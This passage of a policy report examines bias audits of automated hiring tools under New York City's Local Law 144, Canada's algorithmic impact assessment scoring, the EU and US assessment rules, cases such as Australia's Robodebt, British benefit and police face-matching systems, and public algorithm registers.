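The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The students may also have missed audits posted on obscure pages. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Two employers using identical software can have different duties, because those duties depend on how much weight each employer says it gives to the output.

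Employers also have financial reasons not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing a low impact ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise struggle to get, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish. Employers with bad results therefore have more to lose by publishing. If some withhold their audits for this reason, the published ones will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

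### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city has no central register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

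In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. The two findings are consistent because one audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and an audit reports 20 of them, the chance of at least one low ratio is about 56%, assuming the ratios vary independently.

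The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half of all hiring tools discriminate. In the city's worked example, Native American women have an impact ratio of 0.789, based on 7 selections among 17 applicants. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The group also makes up less than 2% of the sample, so a real auditor could have left it out. Including such small groups can produce false alarms, but if auditors leave them out, nobody checks how the tool treats them.

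About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of real applicants' records. The rule allows this when auditors have too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but the city has set no standards for test data. In some of these reports, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in others the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither type of test data seems able to show how the tool affects real people.

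Even audits with real data can be hard to connect to a particular employer. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington had posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. The rule permits this, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the published audit describes JetBlue's applicants. The researchers could not identify the type of job in 62% of all the audits.

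The required audit can also miss disparities in scoring tools, because it compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and employers rarely invite everyone above the median to interview. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the women's impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

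Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. This comes close to audit-washing, which the law makes easier by letting auditors set their own pass marks.

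### How missing data changes the result

Most applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and in 83% of the audits this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information outnumbered the rest. The city bars auditors from using inferred demographic data, so they report how many applicants have missing information and leave them out of the calculation.

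Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. For any one group, they assumed that everyone of unknown identity belonged to it. The lowest possible selection rate comes from supposing that the tool rejected all of these people, and the highest from supposing that it selected them all:

selected / (known + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

For example, a tool might select 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, while the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.80. But if all 50 unknown applicants belong to the first group, its selection rate could be as low as 40 / 150, or 26.7%, if the tool selected none of them, and as high as 90 / 150, or 60%, if it selected them all. Dividing these rates by 50% gives impact ratios from 0.53 to 1.20,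 so the real figure could indicate a severe disadvantage or a clear advantage.

With this method, 70% of impact ratios across the audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that its assumption is extreme, because people who withhold their race are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried dividing these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as applicants whose race was known. On this more realistic assumption, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

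Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race. They normally know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the law doesn't require them to publish that number. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 in the example, the group's selection rate is lowest when only the 30 rejected applicants are added to the group (40 / 130) and highest when only the 20 selected ones are added (60 / 120). With the top rate still at 50%, the range shrinks to between 0.62 and 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require auditors to report results for applicants of unknown group, along with bounds like these.

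### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An audit can combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling gives the auditor larger samples, but it can also make a disparity disappear. Here is a hypothetical tool that screens applicants for two jobs:

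| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 120 of 300 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 208 of 400 (52%) | 1.04 |

Black applicants do worse in both jobs but slightly better in the combined figures. This happens because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends a larger share of applicants of every race. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that a disparity can also disappear from combined figures when a tool favours a group in one job and disadvantages it in another.

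Bommasani and colleagues showed that something similar happens with real applicants. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screens people by how they play short online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like those employees. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data agreement did not allow pymetrics to veto or edit the research.

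When the researchers pooled the data from all positions, the tool passed the four-fifths test. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then examined each position separately, counting only ratios below 0.8 that were statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them. The figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

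The affected positions drew many applicants, so these percentages understate how many people encountered the problem. About 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates went to positions that disadvantaged their group. If the tool had recommended these candidates at the same rate as the most selected group, roughly 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have gone forward. The company had tried to remove bias from each of its models before use.

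The pooled calculation was not an audit under Local Law 144, and its data predate the law's enforcement. But the city's official example of an audit also combines applicants from several employers into one table, so an auditor who followed it could have given these models a clean result. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators and auditors to calculate impact ratios for each position.

Their study is also limited because it covers one vendor with an unusual method, and only about 40% of applicants stated their race. It has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it cannot show that a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. In a summary for Stanford HAI, the same researchers write that such tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the paper. To show an increase, they would have needed to know whom these employers would have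 chosen without the software. Hiring without it is not free of bias either. The paper cites an earlier experiment with fictitious CVs at large American companies, which found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

The same records showed that some applicants were repeatedly screened out, a harm that impact ratios do not measure. Among people who applied for four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected by chance if the outcomes were independent. The vendor kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so a poor result could hurt someone's applications to several employers. An audit that compares groups will not detect this harm if the people affected come from every group.

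### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 as Audit Report 2024-N-6. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the audit's main conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if the helpline had routed every call correctly, DCWP might not have received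 many complaints, because applicants who get no notice may never learn that software rejected them.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none of them proven, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had taken the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by university researchers and the ACLU. Its review could therefore assess how well companies that had published something complied, but could not find any that had ignored the law altogether.

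DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because the agency had hardly looked beyond the companies that had published audits. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and closer technical review. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under this law and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

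Enforcement may be getting tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive DCWP with more money and staff under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The warning covers the agency's work in general. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public, although a case could have ended without publicity. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithms affect the city's own employees but leaves the audit requirement unchanged.

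### The case for the law, and how to repair it

Supporters can reasonably argue that somebody had to go first. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents Local Law 144 as an example of a city acting without comprehensive national legislation. The law created a market for auditors and made figures public that outsiders had never had. It also produced the audits that Gerchick and colleagues criticise. Some employers may well have dropped or corrected a tool after a poor result, but there is no documented case in this research, and Wright and colleagues conclude that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has gone up or down.

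In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and the model. Some auditors also feared that the law's loose wording would let less scrupulous firms choose whichever data gave the best result.

Many of the proposed reforms would cost little. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and the agency to keep every version of the audit on a public website in a standard format. Auditors would state the tool's version, explain how they combined the data and measure disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use. Audits would also cover more groups, including disabled and older applicants. A register alone would not end null compliance, because employers could still decide that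 their tools were out of scope. The city could address this by requiring them to declare and justify that decision.

Auditing each position separately is difficult. In the pymetrics data, fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough information on Black applicants for the test. An audit limited to single positions would leave the rest untested, while a pooled audit hides differences between jobs. Publishing both would make sense, with related jobs grouped where there is too little data to test them separately.

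The missing pass mark is the hardest gap to fill. Other states have so far taken different approaches, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, intended or not, but it does not require audits. Connecticut drew on New York's law for rules that start in October 2027, but requires written notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

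A city could combine the two approaches by requiring an audit and investigating when the ratio is low. A ratio below 0.8 should probably not trigger an automatic ban, because small samples can fall below that line by chance and a vendor could stay above it by choosing which jobs to pool. Attaching consequences to the ratio would also give employers a stronger motive to claim that their tools fall outside the law, so the city would first have to fix the definition of which tools are covered.

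## Do impact assessments stop harmful systems in public services?

New York's hiring law calls for a check on tools that employers already use or are about to use. An impact assessment should come earlier, while a public body can still redesign a system or drop it. Canada has run such a scheme for its federal departments since 2019, and the European Union and the United States have since written their own. These assessments make officials write down the risks, and some bring in outside reviewers, but they rarely give anyone outside the project the power to refuse it. In Australia and South Africa, it took court cases to establish that large automated benefits schemes were unlawful.

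### How Canada scores a system

Canada's rules cover automated systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The department that wants the system fills in an online questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and must publish the final results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department has taken to reduce that risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

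The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the current wording of the questions. Some are factual, such as who built the system and whether the algorithm is a trade secret. Others require officials to judge, for instance, whether the effect on people's economic interests will be little, moderate, high or very high, and how easily the department could reverse a decision. The mitigation questions include ones on consultation, privacy, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision.

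Suppose a department wants software that recommends whether to approve applications for a disability benefit. The maximum scores below come from the official guide, but the answers and points are invented.

| Risk area | Some of the department's answers | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Serves disadvantaged groups; clients have complained about the existing service | 14 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built it | 9 | 17 |
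| Algorithm | It learns from past cases and is hard to explain | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | Concerns social assistance | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrong refusal could last for months and damage someone's health | 33 | 52 |
| Data | Combines personal information from several sources | 28 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | | 98 | 169 |

The raw score is 98 out of 169, or 58%, which puts the system at Level III, "high impact". If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, the form deducts 15% from the raw score. With 62 mitigation points (80.5%), the score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and the system drops to Level II, but with 61 points (79.2%) it stays at Level III.

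The level determines what the department must do next. The duties below follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in 2024, before its 2025 amendments.

| Level | Score | Outside expert review and public notice | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Not required | The system may | None |
| II | 26–50% | Required | The system may | None |
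| III | 51–75% | Required | A person must | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Required, with stricter terms | A person must | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

One mitigation point could therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision on a disability claim. The same is true for any system with a raw score between 87 and 99. Because the form adds all mitigation points together, the point could come from a measure unrelated to the main danger. For example, a department with a thorough privacy process could make up for having consulted no disabled people.

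Adding up the scores causes a similar problem on the risk side. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none in the other areas would score 31% and be rated Level II. No real system would have that profile, but it shows that grave consequences alone don't determine the level. The official guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On a risk question, this treats an unknown risk as a low one. Some questions offer "unsure" as an answer and ask for an explanation, which seems better.

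At every level, a department must consult its lawyers before it develops or buys the system, test and monitor the results, and offer people a way to challenge decisions. From Level II upwards, it must also commission a peer review and publish at least a summary of it before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Peer review is the scheme's main protection against officials judging their own project too kindly, though the department chooses the reviewers.

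Published assessments show both features of the scoring. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, published one on an older version of the form with a raw score of 54, which the deduction lowered to 46, at Level II. A system for handling recalculations of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, had a raw score of 30 and came out at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. It therefore needed neither peer review nor notice to clients. To reassure readers, the assessment states that officers will go ahead with a recalculation if a client asks about their file, but a client who has never heard of the system has less reason to ask.

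### How many assessments departments have published

Departments were slow to start doing impact assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one had been published, by the Treasury Board, and that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry one out. By August 2024 the total had reached 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group. Nearly half concerned the immigration department.

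That number looks small beside the 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies that *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted in the government's first AI register, released in November 2025. But dividing one number by the other would not give a compliance rate, because the register appeared 15 months after the count of assessments and includes systems still in development and tools that play no part in decisions about people. *Bureaucratic Silences* found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. That leaves about 57 others, but it is still unclear how many assessments there should be, because software used only by staff can influence whether a claimant gets paid.

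Calculating a proper compliance rate would require a list of every system the directive covers, with a link to each system's assessment. Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, suggested such links while the register was still a proposal. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she writes that assessments should be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)".

Treasury Board officials told the World Privacy Forum that the quality of assessments is also uneven. The Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that departments can fill in the form without working with the Treasury Board's specialist team, which oversees compliance and offers help. The people who want the system answer the questions. A wrong answer might remain until a peer reviewer or a reader of the published form notices it, and Level I assessments have no peer reviewer.

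The government has revised the rules several times in response to criticism. Amendments in June 2025 aimed to increase transparency, clarify senior officials' responsibility and improve testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The form now includes questions about whether officials considered a process without automation and why they preferred to automate.

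### The European and American versions

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it will affect and how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. This assessment is separate from the conformity assessment, which is mainly the developer's job.

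The assessment produces no score or impact level. The deployer sends the results to a national supervisory authority but doesn't have to wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the system. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages participation by affected groups only "where appropriate". EU lawmakers have postponed the duty, along with the other rules for these high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet judge it by its results.

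The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on pilots of a similar tool, its own fundamental rights assessment for algorithms, and recommended exploring how to align it with Article 27. It also called for a clearer explanation of how the assessment relates to the others officials have to complete, and for less duplication when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Shared assessments would save work but could miss risks that depend on local caseworkers or residents.

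American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not build the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Agencies must also monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to appeal.

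The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place and required them to stop using any high-impact system that fell short. The requirement to stop makes it stronger on paper than the European rule, but each agency decides for itself whether its system is high-impact and whether it complies. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI systems listed Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for immigration officers, as high-impact and already deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using the app, had not yet finished its impact assessment.

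An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after concluding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must track each waiver and report it to OMB. The first ground makes sense, since delaying a system that detects dangerous faults could lead to deaths. The second is much broader, and the officer who grants the waiver often has the job of promoting AI within the agency. The memorandum does not oblige agencies to publish the assessments themselves, so an outsider may learn that an assessment exists without seeing its findings.

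### Robodebt and the question of legal authority

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a hard test for any questionnaire because its main fault was its legal basis. Welfare payments depended on what people earned in each fortnight. To find overpayments, the government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the average as their earnings in every fortnight. People received a demand for money unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier.

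Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Their income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the calculation would suggest that they had hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, when they had earned nothing. The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that social security law did not allow it to establish a debt in this way. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

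Canada's form includes a question about whether the project will require new policy or legal authority, and why. Australian officials faced much the same question with Robodebt. The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Officials nevertheless sent the proposal to ministers with a statement that it needed no change in the law. On the Canadian form, they could have ticked "no" and written a sentence of justification. A duty to consult lawyers early would not have helped much either, since officials had received the right advice and proceeded regardless.

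Another question is whether every key decision point in the system is linked to "the relevant legislation, policy or procedures". The word "or" makes this a much weaker check, because a link to an internal procedure is enough. Robodebt's averaging step could have passed on that basis, even though parliament had not granted the power to do it.

The question most likely to have exposed the scheme asks officials to describe the criteria and operations they use to process clients' data. Officials answering honestly would have written that the system divides annual income by 26. Any welfare lawyer who read that on a public website before launch could have seen the problem, but this depended on officials being candid, the answer being published and somebody noticing it. The score would have given little warning, because the form treats a system as riskier if it is secret or hard to explain, and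 dividing by 26 is not secret or hard to explain.

South Africa had a related failure even though the legal paperwork was in order. Its Social Relief of Distress grant paid R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no income. Regulations passed in April 2022 limited applications to an online form and authorised automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

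Officials filling in Canada's form could truthfully have cited a regulation for each of these checks. But in January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026. Asking about legal authority can reveal that a rule is missing, but not whether an existing rule is lawful or sensible.

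Other questions on the Canadian form might have worked better here. They cover which clients will suffer most from the system and how badly it could hurt people it wrongly excludes. The answers should have been alarming for a grant to the destitute that is available only online. The form also has a yes-or-no question about whether people can challenge a decision. South Africa could have answered yes and received credit for its appeal process, even though appeals were also online-only and many of the people affected could not use them.

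### Britain's benefit models

In Australia, the danger came from a rule that anyone could have read. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning, and the harm from that may show up only when results are compared across groups. One of its models flags possibly fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of the country's main working-age benefit. Staff then decide whether to pay the flagged requests.

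The department analysed the model's fairness in February 2024. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and it became public that December. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities in referrals by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department still judged it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, mainly because a person made the final decision. It had not analysed the results by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

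The department's reasoning is only partly convincing. A caseworker can prevent a wrongful refusal, but the referral itself can delay money to an applicant who has none. Amsterdam's officials counted an unjustified investigation as a harm in itself. The disparities in referrals don't prove discrimination, because rates of fraud may differ between groups. To settle the matter, the department would have to publish the model's false positive rate for each group.

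In 2026 the DWP used live claims to test another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review. Live testing is better than relying on old records, which misled Amsterdam. It is most informative if staff also review a random sample of claims without knowing which ones the model picked. Otherwise the department cannot calculate the false positive rate for any group. The test also burdens claimants, because a review can mean producing bank statements and answering questions under threat of losing the payment. An assessment made beforehand should therefore set how large a gap between groups would end the test.

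### What police did with a bad result

British police can search the Police National Database for a face, for example from a security camera, and get a list of possible matches from millions of stored images. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the face-matching software for the government, which published the results in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search returned a possible match when the person was not in the database. These are the results at one of the settings tested.

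| Person searched for | Searches that returned a false match | Expected false matches in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

At that setting, a search for a Black person who was not in the database was almost 140 times as likely to return a false match as one for a white person. Most of the problem affected Black women, which the combined result for Black people does not show. A match is only a lead, and an officer is supposed to compare the images before acting on it. But when the match is false, the officer begins that comparison with an innocent woman already presented as a possible suspect.

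The gap depends on the threshold, the degree of similarity two faces need before the software reports a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones. According to documents reported by the Guardian in December 2025, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to raise the threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the order the following month.

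That decision is harder to judge because the police did not show how many of the lost leads were correct. If most were correct, the higher threshold left crimes unsolved, but if most were wrong, it mainly removed false suspects. The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm, in which independent tests had found no statistically significant bias, and planned to try it out in 2026. In the meantime, people were still exposed to a risk that the authorities had already measured.

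British public bodies had a legal duty to look for this kind of bias well before then. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The national database shows that this duty achieves little if the organisation that wants the tool can also decide to use it despite the findings. Young and Kneese (2025) raise the same concern in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drawing on their work on a computer vision pilot in San José, California. They think the most important question about any assessment is how the organisation responds to the evidence.

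### Can an assessment question the policy itself?

All of these systems served a goal that somebody had already chosen, such as recovering overpayments or narrowing the group of people who receive a grant. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that a check which begins after that choice may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this danger bias laundering. Officials turn a political choice into a technical target, auditors measure how well the system meets it, and the policy returns to the public with an auditor's approval. This can happen without bad faith. A version of Robodebt that made the same errors for every ethnic group would have passed a bias test.

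There is good evidence that assessments tend to come too late. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of impact assessment, reports that several studies found assessments took place after the key policy decisions. In one study, some health assessments never reached the decision-makers because the assessors had not finished in time. Canada's questionnaire begins at the design phase, when a department has usually decided to automate and may have a budget for it.

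The form's wording reflects that timing, and two of its questions give officials no easy way to say that the project is a bad idea. The first is what would happen without the system. The listed answers are that the department could not deliver the service at all or on time, that costs would be too high, that quality would be lower or that the department would miss its targets. An official who thinks that little would change has to choose "other". The second is how well the system will meet clients' needs, and the answers run from "slightly effective" to "very effective".

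The reply to Ragnedda and Ruiu's objection is that governments could correct these faults of timing and authority. In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues proposed a process (AI Now Institute, 2023) in which a public agency would assess a system before acquiring it, invite public comment and then give people time to challenge the agency if it had failed to deal with their concerns. Before acquisition, people can still dispute the system's goal, and the agency has not yet spent money it would be reluctant to write off. Ragnedda and Ruiu don't reject assessments, but they want existing ones to establish who chose the objective, who controls the data and the model, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. They also want affected communities to have a say in the objective before deployment.

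A group consulted about a system may have no power to stop it. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check well before the live pilot, and the city went ahead anyway. Singh and Elish (2023) studied impact assessments in other fields and found that the fields differ on what counts as an impact and on who has the authority to demand changes after an assessment. Both matter for public services, because if the form counts only measurable effects, the person with the power to act may never learn of the humiliation a false accusation causes.

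In Canada, the Treasury Board can refuse to approve a system, but only if the system scores at least 76% on an impact assessment based on its own department's answers. The ministers who decide also belong to the government that wants the policy. Ministers supported Australia's Robodebt scheme, so their colleagues would have been unlikely to refuse it unless they had seen the legal advice.

An independent body could do better if it had the right to see that legal advice and to block a system until the department had answered its objections in public. But it could also delay useful systems, leaving the existing process in place with whatever bias its caseworkers have. Voters elect governments to choose policies, so the body would have no mandate to overrule a lawful but harsh benefits policy just because it disliked the policy. It could reasonably refuse a system that has no legal basis, that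 its makers have not tested on the people it will affect, or whose errors those people have no practical way to correct. Robodebt would have failed at least the first of those tests, provided that the body saw what the government's own lawyers had written.

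## Can assurance open a system to the public and to auditors?

Publishing Robodebt's calculation might have exposed its flaw, but other systems would stay obscure even if all their code were public. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. The owner may keep a system secret, the people who look at it may lack the technical knowledge, or it may be so complex that even experts cannot follow it. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that adds up weights for many words. Anyone can read the weights, but they don't amount to a reason a person would give for calling a message spam.

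| Source of opacity | Usual remedies | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Public registers, published documentation, confidential access for auditors | Systems the owner leaves out and details it withholds |
| Lack of technical knowledge | Plain-language summaries, or experts who examine the system on the public's behalf | Whatever the summary simplifies away |
| Complexity | Tests of behaviour, explanation methods, simpler models | Why the model gave a particular result, and how it will treat cases nobody has tried |

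A system can be open to auditors without being open to the public. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes "transparency", the availability of information about a system, from "auditability", whether independent people can examine it against set standards. A company that shows its model to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement has an auditable system, even if the public learns little. Another company might publish hundreds of pages about its model but keep no logs of individual decisions, so nobody could investigate a complaint about a decision made months ago.

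### What developers write down

Developers usually describe a model to outsiders in a model card, a short document that states what the model is for, how well it performs and which groups they tested it on. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it and how they labelled it. A system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards. A datasheet for Amsterdam's Smart Check would have shown readers that the system's labels were staff opinions.

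Developers write these documents themselves and may leave out bad results. Many write very little. Verma and colleagues report that people in the industry tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional, because developers move quickly and often work on several projects at once. The rules on what to record are also vaguer than in fields such as healthcare. The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, though mainly for authorities and assessors.

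### Public registers in three places

Documentation is little use to people who don't know a system exists, so governments have begun to publish registers of the algorithms they use.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Algorithm Register | Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Annual list under Local Law 35 |
| Who has to report | Central government bodies agreed to register high-risk AI by the end of 2025 | Central departments and some of their agencies, under government policy | City agencies, by law |
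| What belongs in it | AI systems and simpler algorithms | Tools that strongly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly | Tools that use AI or similar analysis, help make decisions and materially affect the public |
| Entries | 1,450 (June 2026) | 33 (January 2025), with more since | 86 (for 2025) |

The Dutch register is by far the largest, and it grew by 40% in the eleven months to June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Only 41 of its entries concern high-risk AI systems. Officials class another 653 as "impactful algorithms" and the rest as "other". The wide scope is a strength, because simple rules can do great harm. The Dutch data protection authority gives the example of decision rules that contain no AI but help to award or recover benefits. Robodebt fits that description. New York's list would probably have left Robodebt out, because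 dividing a year's income by 26 is not really "predictive analytics".

The Netherlands Court of Audit came closest to finding out how many AI systems are missing from the register when it asked 70 government organisations what they used. They named 433 AI systems they were using or had used, and 5% of these were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). Not all of them had to be registered, and 167 were still experiments. In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. It called for compulsory registration. A month later the minister was exploring the idea, according to a government document published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch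 senate. The authority was still worried about progress in March 2026 and warned that organisations often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The register may therefore contain more AI systems than its categories suggest.

Britain's algorithmic transparency standard asks for a short summary for general readers and a longer technical record. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. Departments can also withhold information for reasons such as national security.

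Register entries also need to be kept up to date. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check still describes the 2023 pilot in the present tense. It lists the personal data the model used and links to a data protection assessment, but gives no results from the pilot, which ended the project.

### New York's list and the state's audit

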